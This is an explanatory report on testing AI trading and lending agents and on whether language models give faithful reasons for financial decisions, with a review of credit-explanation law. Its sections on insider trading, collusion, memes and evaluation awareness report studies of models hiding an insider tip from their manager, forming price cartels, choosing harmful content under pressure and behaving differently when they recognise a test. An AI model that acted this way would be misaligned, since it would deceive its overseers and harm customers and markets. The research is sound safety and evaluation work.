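A test in a simulated market also depends on whether the other traders behave like real ones. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) put language models into a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices. When people trade this way, prices usually move towards the level at which supply matches demand. This happened less well when language models traded, and the models behaved very differently from one another. A firm's test result may therefore depend on which model it uses for the other traders.

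*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether language models change trading style as people do. The agents traded S&P 500 stocks in a simulation of 2024. Every ten trading days, they could compare their returns with what another style would have earned, and switch. Their choices only partly matched theories of investor behaviour. However, *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* found that adding language-model investors reproduced a known pattern that simpler agents had missed, in which shares near their all-time high tend to earn lower returns afterwards. But a simulator that reproduces past patterns can still mispredict how people will respond to a new kind of trader.

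The Lucas critique of economic forecasting also applies to simulators fitted to old records. Suppose records show that a share usually rises by 1% in the hour after a company announces good results. An agent that immediately buys £1 million of the share pushes the price up by 0.02% and earns about 0.98%. If 50 firms do the same, their purchases push the price up by the full 1% at once and leave no profit. A simulator fitted to the old records still shows a profit, because its traders take an hour to react.

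When profits shrink, firms may borrow more to keep up their returns. Hall saw this happen as a young trader in the 1990s, when LTCM's success led other funds and banks to hire mathematicians to look for the same kinds of profit. He argues that the extra borrowing makes a popular strategy more sensitive to sudden market changes.

A tester can run 1, 10 and 50 copies of an agent and let the simulated traders learn from what happens. She can then trade a small amount of real money and compare the price movements with the simulator's predictions. This comparison is the best check on the simulator, but a £1 million trial can't show what happens when 50 firms trade the same way, or what strategies competitors will invent in response.

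### Backtests that contain the answers

Language-model agents can do well on historical data because the model's training data covers what happened next, as with Gemini and the false White House report. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested five published trading systems, all using GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The systems traded NASDAQ-100 shares in two periods that the researchers considered comparable, mid-2021 and the second half of 2024. All five did much worse in the later period.

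The researchers conclude that the systems had been recognising the past rather than forecasting. That is plausible, but two periods can differ in many ways, and a strategy can also fail because the market has changed. Both tests used historical prices, so the second tested the systems on unseen data, not in live trading.

*Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) notes that information about later events may already be in a model's weights, so hiding later news articles from the agent isn't enough to keep that information out of its decisions. *From Knowing to Doing* cites evidence that telling a model to ignore what it remembers doesn't work either. It instead disguises the data and tests the disguise by trying ten methods of identifying the companies. Disguising the data changed both the agents' trades and their scores, which suggests that the company names had influenced their decisions.

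Small timing errors can also create false profits. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* examined a rule that buys a share for one day after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule's result depended on how the backtest timed the trades, and the difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed. If a headline appears five minutes after the close, a real trader has to wait until the next morning, when the price may already have moved. A backtest that lets the agent trade at that day's closing price records a profit that no real trader could have earned.

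Live trading removes these advantages. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed two groups of agents. In the first, 3,505 agents traded users' real money in a market of 12 cryptocurrency tokens for 21 days. The second group ran from June to August 2026, mostly trading pretend accounts of $10,000 at live prices. Neither group showed any skill at predicting whether prices would rise or fall. The second group lost money and did worse than its benchmark of ordinary retail traders. Users chose the agents' settings and wrote strategies for them, so the poor results don't come from the models alone.

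*When Agents Trade* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that some agents made money in live markets and often beat buying and holding the asset. But results varied widely. One agent gained 39.66% on the cryptocurrency ether in one set-up and lost money on bitcoin. When results vary this much, a few agents' gains are weak evidence of lasting skill.

In a live test, a tester can't rerun a trading day with one condition changed. Tests on past data from after a model's training cut-off can be repeated, but the usable period shrinks whenever a developer releases a newer model. Neither method can include a crisis that hasn't happened. Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a concern Breeden raised in June 2026, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*.

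### Why test results expire

Even a thorough test's results apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. If the agent keeps learning, a long calm period can undo its training for a crisis. Suppose it estimates the value of holding a position as w₁ + w₂c, where c is 1 in a crisis and 0 otherwise, and sells when the estimate is below zero. It passes its test with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −3, since its estimate in a crisis is −2. Then a long boom teaches it that holding is worth 4 on calm days. Calm days change only w₁, which rises to 4, so the estimate in a crisis becomes +1. The agent will now hold the position in a crisis, although it has seen no new evidence about crises.

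This is a small case of catastrophic forgetting, which can happen across thousands of shared weights in a neural network. Developers can reduce it by mixing old crisis data into the new training data. Hall notes that new instructions can also override what a language model learned earlier. A bank could therefore change its agent's behaviour by editing a prompt, without retraining the model.

Other traders can also change an agent by influencing what it learns, which is called opponent shaping. Suppose a competitor sells heavily whenever the agent places a large order, so that large orders lose money and the agent learns to place small ones. The agent may keep placing small orders for months after the competitor leaves the market. A firm that tested the agent without other traders would not have seen this. Freezing the agent's weights prevents such changes, but it also stops the agent from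 adapting when the market changes.

Gradual changes are easy to overlook. Zeng and colleagues warn that small errors can build up as firms repeatedly retrain their models. Suppose a lender investigates only if retraining changes its average predicted default rate by more than 0.5 percentage points. Twelve monthly increases of 0.3 points would raise the rate by 3.6 points without triggering an investigation. The lender should therefore compare each new version with both last month's version and the one it originally approved.

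Retesting after each update doesn't cover the time between tests, so firms also need to monitor agents in live use. An unusual run of sales can trigger a limit on trading or a kill switch, both of which Hall considers necessary. But monitoring only detects behaviour after it has started, and in Wang and Saxena's simulation hundreds of agents could sell within four minutes. The FCA plans to extend its incident-reporting rules to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500. These reports could help firms learn from each other's near-misses, but only the ones that somebody noticed.

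### Firms that sell together

Some dangers appear only when many firms' agents trade at once. Suppose 40 firms each have an agent that sells £25 million of a bond in 10% of scenarios, and buyers can absorb £200 million in a day without much trouble. If the agents decide independently, total sales exceed that amount in only about 1.5% of scenarios. If they all respond to the same trigger, all 40 sell in 10% of scenarios, for a total of £1 billion. Each firm's own test gives the same result in both cases.

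There is growing evidence that language models make similar decisions. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten language-model forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. The usual formula for the effective number of independent forecasters is

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. A value of 1.4 for ten forecasters implies a correlation of about 0.68. At that level, even a thousand of them would be worth fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

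Ross and colleagues found that the shared part of models' trading decisions grew with the models' general ability. Across the 21 possible pairs of seven models, a pair's average ability explained 47% to 58% of the variation in correlation, depending on how they measured ability. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. They conclude that using models from more companies won't address the main cause of the correlation.

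That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The researchers list eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs, which is too few to rule out an effect. Their measure also counts any shared response that the gap between price and value doesn't explain, and some of those responses could be sensible. Similarity can also help, as it did in their simulated market when the traders' information was accurate.

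Hall accepts that AI traders might be as varied as human ones if they use different data and plan over different periods. But he expects them to become more alike in the medium term, because investors will move money to whichever design performs best. He also suggests that human traders' limited ability to process information makes markets more resilient, since people notice different things.

The threat to the financial system is still mostly a future one. Breeden wrote in April 2026 that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, although the risk could grow quickly. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited. The committee warned that agents could drain deposits or investments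 quickly even if each one was working as intended. *Agentic Trading* finds no studies of how large numbers of these agents affect markets, so the evidence for herding comes from simulations and from comparisons of models' answers.

The obvious remedy is to test firms' agents together. Through Project Logos, the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are studying AI portfolio managers in simulated markets. A supervisor could also give every firm's agent the same scenarios and add up their orders. This would show whether the agents sell at the same time, and it wouldn't require a realistic simulated market. But it would not show how the first sales affect later ones, and it would miss funds outside the supervisor's reach. Computer Weekly reports that the authorities are also considering limiting or stopping trading across a whole market. This could interrupt a crash caused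 by agents nobody had tested together, but investors who urgently needed to sell would be unable to.

If a joint test finds herding, somebody has to change an agent that works well on its own. A firm that gave up the best available model to make the market more varied would bear the cost itself, while its competitors shared the benefit. Ross and colleagues think solving this may require coordination between firms.

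## Do language models give the real reasons for their financial decisions?

Unlike a network trained only on order books, a language-model agent can answer in fluent English when asked why it sold a bond. It writes that answer the same way it writes everything else, by predicting what text comes next, without using a record of the computation that led to the sale. A manager who gets a sensible answer may therefore mistakenly think she no longer has an explanation problem.

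### Reasons written after the decision

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network uses all the text so far to score every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. When a manager asks why the agent sold, her question and the record of the sale become part of that text. A model that has learned from thousands of trading reports can write a plausible reason for almost any sale, whether or not that reason influenced the sale.

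*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows how a model can report a decision it never made. Shkolnikov told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. The text up to "DONE" was the same in every run, so the network was in the same state each time and can't have held a different secret choice in each run; the choice appeared only when he asked for it. When he instead wrote a secret choice into the prompt, the models assigned it about 99.9% probability.

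The models' explanations followed the same pattern, giving reasons for whichever choice was already in the text. A trading agent that explains a sale afterwards could likewise be justifying whatever the record shows.

Many models now write reasoning text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This is better evidence of the model's reasons than an explanation written afterwards, because the answer depends partly on the chain of thought. But the model can also use information from the prompt without mentioning it.

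### Changing one input and reading the explanation

Researchers test whether explanations are faithful by changing one input and, if the decision changes, checking whether the explanation mentions that input. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan files and explain each decision. A tester takes 500 files, changes only the applicant's name, and finds that the decision changes in 20 of them. Three of the 20 new explanations mention the name, and the other 17 cite income or debt. If the name caused all 20 changes, the explanations were faithful about it in 15% of those cases.

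A tester who changes the applicant's name in 500 files first needs to know how often the model's decisions change by chance. If 2% of unaltered files get a different decision on a second run, she should expect about ten changes even if the name has no effect. She also learns nothing about inputs she didn't think to change. She can check a counterfactual explanation by rerunning the model with the change it describes, but "the applicant's income was too low" doesn't specify a change to test.

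Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The models could often answer these questions without much written reasoning, so the figures may not carry over to a long credit assessment.

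OpenAI reached a more hopeful conclusion in December 2025. In its tests, a monitor that read a model's chain of thought detected misbehaviour much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers, and detection generally improved when the model reasoned for longer. The two results are compatible. A bank can use the chain of thought to catch some problems without treating it as a complete list of the reasons for a decision.

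### Mortgage files that differ only in race

Bowen, Stein and colleagues carried out the first half of this test on mortgage lending in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024). They took 1,000 real US applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for every combination of two races and three credit scores. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's most advanced models at the time, to assess each of the 6,000 versions separately, saying whether to approve the loan and choosing an interest rate.

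The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with identical files, and its interest rates for them were 0.35 points higher. Both gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the rate gap was 0.47 points. On an average loan of $334,000, that rate gap would cost the borrower about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years.

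The researchers also tried less direct signals of race, and in another experiment they told the model to "use no bias".

| How the file signalled race | Approval gap (percentage points) | Interest-rate gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Stated, with an instruction to use no bias | None detectable | 0.14 |
| Applicant's name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| Applicant's city | Not statistically significant | 0.06 |

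When the researchers separately asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate, it replied that its responses "do not take into account any personal characteristics of individuals". The experiment's results contradict this, but the reply was a general claim, not an explanation of a specific decision. The lending prompt allowed only a decision and a rate, so the audit doesn't show what reason the model would have given for refusing a particular loan.

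Another model in the study, Claude 3 Opus, did give reasons. It declined to answer about a quarter of the prompts that described the applicant as Black, often writing that it was uncomfortable making a recommendation from limited information, especially when the file included race. Yet it answered nearly all the prompts about white applicants, whose files contained the same amount of information and also stated their race, so the reason it gave can't be the whole reason. When it did answer, it approved Black applicants 9.8 points less often.

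All eight models in the study recommended higher rates for Black applicants, but the models date from 2024 or earlier. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) used a similar design with randomness switched off, and counted how many profiles received a different rate when only the applicant's race changed. This count can reveal bias that cancels out in an average. If a model charges Black applicants half a point more on half of the profiles and half a point less on the rest, the average gap is zero even though race affected every rate.

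In the most recent audit, Gemma 3 12B approved mortgage applications at similar rates, and with similar confidence, whether the names were associated with Black or white Americans. The audit, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), is a draft by two Bank of England researchers giving their own views, and it compared 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in those names. Newer models may be fairer, but this audit isn't directly comparable with the earlier one by Bowen and colleagues. Names had a much smaller effect than stated race in the earlier audit. A gap of 1.3 percentage points would also mean only about 20 extra refusals in 1,500 applications. Tripathy and Buckmann didn't ask for interest rates, where Bowen and colleagues had found the most consistent gaps.

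### An inside tip and a false report

The best-known case of a language model giving a false reason for a trade comes from a 2023 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn. GPT-4 played a trading agent at a fictional firm that was under pressure to improve its results. A colleague told it about an unannounced merger, although the scenario made clear that management disapproved of insider trading. GPT-4 bought shares on the tip in about three-quarters of runs. In about nine out of ten of those, it hid the tip from its manager and credited the trade to something else, such as its market analysis.

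The researchers varied the system instructions, the amount of pressure on the model, the apparent risk of getting caught and whether the model had a private space to reason in. The instructions ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging misconduct, and Shkolnikov notes that they greatly changed how often the model traded on the tip.

Early attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed success. A researcher on *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024), a Bank of Italy study, wrote in a forum post about failing to reproduce the insider trade. The team then designed a different test, in which a model played the chief executive of a financial firm and could use customers' money to repay the firm's debts. GPT-4o did so in every baseline run. When the researchers asked it in the abstract how someone holding customers' assets might breach their duty, it immediately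 named misuse of those assets. A model could therefore answer a bank's questions about the rules perfectly and still break those rules when acting as an agent.

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, reran the insider-trading scenario on seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. They combined four sets of instructions with five kinds of pressure and ran each combination 100 times per model, or 14,000 single-agent runs in total. Agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. The table shows how this rate varied with the kind of pressure.

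| Condition | Traded on the tip | Hid the tip, among those that traded |
|---|---|---|
| Existential threat | 41.5% | 90.4% |
| High risk of getting caught | 22.1% | 89.3% |
| Low risk of getting caught | 45.4% | 88.2% |
| Strong earlier refusal | 33.1% | 95.3% |
| Weak earlier refusal | 35.0% | 91.4% |

A higher risk of getting caught halved the number of trades but hardly changed how often the agents that traded hid the tip. Of the agents that hid it, 96.5% kept hiding it when the manager asked about it directly. Under ethical instructions, 7% of all runs ended with the agent still hiding the tip, compared with 60% under ruthless instructions.

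Sometimes a model that reported a false reason had written the true one in its private reasoning. In one published example, Llama 3.1 70B wrote in its private reasoning that it had used Sally's tip and needed a reply that concealed this. It then told Amy that its algorithms had spotted market trends.

Teams traded on the tip more often than single agents did. When one agent gathered information, a second recommended a strategy and a third decided, the team traded on the tip in 68.2% of runs. Onyame and colleagues attribute the rise to coordination. The job descriptions may explain part of it, because the first agent's role was to pass on relevant public and private signals, which gave it a reason to relay the tip.

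The researchers reduced concealment by training the models in two steps. The first step used general examples of honesty unrelated to insider trading, and the share of single-agent runs that ended in sustained concealment fell from 31% to 16%. In the second step, a smaller honesty-trained model corrected each model's own answers token by token, and the share fell to 6%. The agents also traded on the tip less often.

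Shkolnikov doubts that such experiments show that a model has its own plan to deceive. The prompt supplies the character, the pressure and the goal, and the 2023 researchers used settings that let the model pick lower-scoring words by chance. He therefore measured the models' scores for a truthful and a false answer before the software picked one. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points stronger when Amy didn't already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points stronger. This suggests that the chance of misleading her affected the answer. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. For Gemma, it was 59 points with positive wording and 8 with negative wording.

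He also found that giving the models a motive to conceal the tip had much less effect than telling them how to conceal it. This helps a bank decide what to fix, since it can rewrite its own prompts. But a false report is the same problem for a compliance officer whether the plan came from the prompt or the model.

None of the models in these reruns was a leading commercial system, and the closest evidence on such systems comes from outside finance. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, earn points by posting memes, some of them abusive or false. When the models had to earn enough points to stay in the game, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. Nine of them also mentioned the harm less often in their stated reasoning. When GPT-5.1 chose a harmful meme, it mentioned the harm every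 time without this requirement but only 43% of the time with it.

The models could still recognise the harm. They called 88% of 92 memes harmful when asked to judge them on their own, but acknowledged harm in only 53% of the same memes when playing under pressure. The researchers detected acknowledgement with a fixed list of words, so they could have missed unusual phrasings. GPT-5.1's percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 23 choices in each condition, so its exact figures are very uncertain.

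### Herding and price-fixing

Testers can also learn what a trading model relies on without asking it. Suppose an asset will turn out to be worth either 100 or 0, with equal chances, and each trader gets a private tip about which, correct 70% of the time. Two traders have bought, which suggests that both their tips said 100 and raises the chance of 100 to about 84%. If a third trader's tip says 0, she should lower that chance to 70%, which makes the asset worth 70 on average. She should therefore buy if the price is still 50 and sell if it has risen to 84. Buying at 50 is called herding because she follows the other traders and ignores her own tip.

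Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on their private information and made more rational decisions than the human participants. Hansen and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System but give their own views, suggest that wider use of AI investment advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. However, explicitly telling the models to maximise profit could make them herd in situations where following others was profitable.

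This doesn't contradict Wang and Saxena's simulation. Their agents sold together because they had all received the same fake headline, without copying one another.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording substantially changed how high prices went. Earlier pricing algorithms often needed long training and could be exploited by competitors, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out, and language models may avoid both problems.

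Fish and colleagues identify concern about price wars as one cause of the high prices. A model's statements about price wars would be weak evidence of this on their own, as any stated reason would be. A tester could add such statements to the model's reasoning, or remove them, and see whether the price changes. A forced-deviation test, which makes one seller cut its price, could then show whether rivals retaliate.

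Language models also colluded in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they competed to sell several products and divided the market between them. In the simulated auctions of *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels and set minimum prices. Their prompt told them to maximise profit and described risk checks as someone else's job, which may have made collusion more likely. The chat messages are useful evidence because a tester can close the channel and see whether prices fall, but this test doesn't work for an explanation that an agent writes for its manager after the auction.

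### When a model recognises a test

All of these experiments assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a trading agent uses inside information 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it thinks it is in a test. If it recognises 80% of its tests, testers will see misconduct in only 2% of runs. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10%.

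Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. It may have recognised a test in more of them without saying so. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, found a similar effect that year. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert rule-breaking, the rate of this behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote that they were being evaluated, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so the researchers couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Apollo had seen so much evaluation awareness in early testing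 of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

A language model that has information about what its overseers look for might behave or explain itself in ways that satisfy them without giving its real reasons.

The insider-trading scenario is especially easy to recognise. Its text has been public since 2023, and Shkolnikov built tests on it, as did Onyame and colleagues. A model trained on accounts of the experiment may recognise what the testers want to see, much as Gemini recognised the false White House report. A bank would do better to write unpublished scenarios based on its own files, including the usual irrelevant emails and half-finished tasks. It could also compare the agent's behaviour in tests and in ordinary work, though serious misconduct may be too rare in ordinary work for a reliable comparison.

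### Reading the model's activations

If a model's words are unreliable, researchers can look at its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A language model has many layers, and each one adjusts the activations from the layer before. The study of these internal workings is called *mechanistic interpretability*.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025) divides methods for studying the inside of a model into observation and intervention, and applies them to credit risk, bias and false statements by financial language models. Through observation, a researcher might find a pattern of activations that appears whenever a loan file mentions a missed payment. This shows that the model has detected the missed payment, but the model may not use the pattern to decide. To test that, the researcher intervenes by changing the pattern and checking whether the decision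 changes. This is like changing an input, except that the change is made inside the network.

Early work in finance used small models. Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024), in *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, examined how GPT-2 Small identifies possible breaches of fair-lending law. They copied activations between prompts that called for different answers and found five components that significantly affected the result. This showed that the method could work on a financial task, but it did little to explain any model a bank would use, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards.

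Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study found no racial gap in Gemma's decisions but did find one in its activations. For each layer, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between the Black and white versions of the same application. The size of this average difference grew from zero at the start of the network to about 1,200 just before the last layer. The researchers also compared names within the same racial group and found that ordinary differences between names could not explain a gap this large.

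They then added the average difference to the activations of individual applications:

h′ = h + αμ

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, μ is the average difference between the Black and white versions, and α sets the strength of the push. Pushing white applicants' files towards the Black average at certain middle layers turned nearly all approvals into refusals. Pushing Black applicants' files in the opposite direction had much less effect. In Qwen 2.5, pushing Black applicants' files had the larger effect.

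Later layers were less sensitive, even though the racial difference was larger there. To check whether the late signal was just noise, the researchers added the difference from late layers to a middle layer, where it changed decisions too. They conclude that the model carries information about race that could alter its decisions, but has learned to keep it from doing so.

The interventions confirm that the model can use this information, but they don't show that it does so in ordinary decisions, and the equal approval rates suggest that it mostly doesn't. The smallest nonzero α the researchers tried was 5, so every push was at least five times the average difference between the two groups. A model might respond to a push that strong in ways it never would to a real application.

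The hidden signal still matters to a bank that plans to adapt a model. Tripathy and Buckmann made a model's decisions consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 adjustable numbers in a single layer, and another language model found prompts that caused bias without asking for it. They also cite evidence that training a model for an unrelated purpose can accidentally weaken its safeguards. A lender should therefore include the paired-application test when it retests the model after each update.

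The researchers could not identify which parts of the model represented race. They used *sparse autoencoders*, additional networks meant to separate activations into features that people can label, such as "late payment" or "place name", but the racial difference did not correspond to any specific features. They had found a direction in the activations that could change a decision, but couldn't break it down into parts that a loan officer would understand or an engineer could remove.

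This work also requires access to the model's internal numbers, called activations. A bank that rents a closed model from a vendor can change the loan file and read the reply, but it can't inspect or alter the activations. Biancotti and colleagues argue that studying activations will require cooperation between public authorities and private companies.

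## What explanations do the law and supervisors require?

A bank that uses a vendor's closed model may not be able to find out why the model scored an applicant as it did, but it still has to tell her why it refused her. In the United States, this duty comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she did not reach the lender's minimum score, or citing its internal policies, is too vague.

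The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons for denying credit to be factors it actually considered. The lender can't omit a principal reason because it looks odd. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car, which the lender must name even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. A lender whose model turned down an applicant because of her email provider would therefore have to tell her so.

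Regulation B requires the lender to tell a rejected applicant little more than the name of the factor behind the decision. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that she has lived at her address for too short a time, and it needn't tell her what would have got her the loan. The FinRegLab study found that the better software tools could identify the factors reasonably well but mostly failed to identify what would have got the applicant the loan, so the regulation requires roughly what the tools can provide.

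The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, applied it to complex models in two circulars. In May 2022 it said that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by saying its algorithm is too opaque to explain. In September 2023 it warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on the regulation's sample checklist when the real reason isn't there. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too general. The circulars interpret existing duties, so lenders would owe applicants specific reasons even without them.

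Regulation B's standard is hard to meet with a language model, because the reason the model writes may not be the one that produced the refusal. A plausible reason does not comply if it is not the actual one, so the bank would have to check each reason before sending it.

### What European applicants can ask for

European law protects customers who are refused credit through data protection rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to credit scoring in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. As Górski explains, the agency's scoring itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court rejected the argument, previously made by lenders, that a credit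 agency only supplies a score and the lender makes the decision.

In February 2025, the Court ruled on what the information must contain, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. A description of every step would not be enough either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

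The agency can't refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

Some national courts had required less. According to Górski, an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the general weights its system gave to each factor across all cases, and an Austrian court took a similar view. General weights can mislead an individual customer, because income might account for half of a model's weight overall while a missed payment decided that customer's refusal. Because the Court of Justice referred to what was done with the customer's own data, a list of general weights now looks insufficient.

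The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a more direct right. It applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, whereas the GDPR's restriction covers decisions based solely on it. The borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask for a review, which would help an applicant whose signed contract for a better job was not in the model's data.

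The directive also limits the reasons a lender may use. The lender must base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about the borrower's income, expenses and other economic circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate. A lender that relied on which email provider an applicant uses would find this hard to satisfy, however well that information predicts default. The lender's main problem under Regulation B would be having to disclose this reason, but the directive might not allow the lender to use it at all.

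Górski points out that the meaning of "logic" remains unclear. It could mean only the fact that the lender used AI, how the score fits into the lender's procedure, the model's general weights, or the factors that decided one case. A lender might be tempted to choose the cheapest option.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation, data quality and human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027. Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. Górski concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides such a right. That seems correct for ordinary consumer loans. But the directive excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000, so Article 86 may still matter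 for some of the largest loans households take out.

All these rights assume that a customer can use an explanation once she has it. The FCA tested this in an online experiment where people judged AI-assisted loan decisions using different kinds of explanation. The kind of explanation affected how well they judged the decisions, but the effect varied with the type of error, in ways the researchers had not expected. An explanation that helps a customer notice one mistake may therefore not help her notice another. Lenders have good reason to test their refusal letters on real customers before relying on them.

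### Should a lender explain its decision or justify it?

Górski thinks the law should instead require lenders to justify their decisions by setting out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that leads from these to the refusal. He argues that SHAP values and similar outputs were designed for developers, and that lenders who pass them on to customers create a "regulatory fiction", in which they comply formally but the customer learns nothing useful.

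Górski bases his argument on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to give reasons based on the law and the evidence, which the losing party can challenge on appeal, but nobody expects her to report her brain activity or mood while she was deciding. If she relies on an expert witness, she can't just cite the expert's conclusion, and he thinks a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score.

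A faithful explanation doesn't show that a refusal was proper. "We refused you because of your email provider" may be accurate, but the applicant can still object that this is a bad reason. To justify the refusal, the lender would have to defend using that factor. Under European data protection guidance, companies are already expected to explain why the categories of data they use are relevant, which is a step towards justification.

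But a lender can justify a decision with reasons that had nothing to do with it. If it rejected an applicant because of her email provider but blamed her high debts, it could still quote its lending policy, argue soundly from it and meet Górski's standard. The explanation would be useless to her, because paying off the debts wouldn't get her the loan.

The comparison with judges is weaker than it looks for the same reason. A judge's hidden motives may affect one case, but a model applies its hidden rule to every applicant, so a justification that omits the rule leaves thousands of other decisions unexamined. Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. He acknowledges that these models can invent facts. They could also give the wrong reason for a decision even when all the facts they state are correct.

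The two standards work best when applied in order. The lender first establishes which factors produced the refusal, rerunning the customer's file through the model if necessary, and then defends its use of those factors in terms the customer can follow. If it can't defend a factor, it should remove it from the model.

### What American supervisors ask of a model

A bank's supervisor wants to know whether the model is sound across all the bank's loans. In April 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

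The guidance divides validation into three parts. Validators first assess whether the model's design, assumptions and choice of data are sound. They then compare its predictions with what happened, which the agencies call outcomes analysis. Finally, the bank keeps monitoring the model in case its customers or markets change. The people who challenge a model need enough expertise to find its faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

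The agencies do not use the word "explainability" and mention interpretability only once, when they accept that examining a model's theory may be impractical and that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may work better. A bank could therefore validate a complex credit model without explaining individual predictions, as long as it compared the model with others and checked the results.

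The guidance lists several kinds of tests, including tests on data that the developers held back and on data from a different period. These could easily miss a disagreement like the one between the two credit models at 12% unemployment. The guidance also suggests comparing alternative assumptions and methods, which would expose such a disagreement, but only if the validators ran the comparison under conditions that the bank had not yet seen.

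Outcomes analysis also cannot show when a lending model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers, because a bank learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans but not whether the people it refused would have. A model that makes this mistake can still have a record that looks excellent. An explanation is most valuable in these cases because it lets someone notice a bad reason for a refusal without outcome data.

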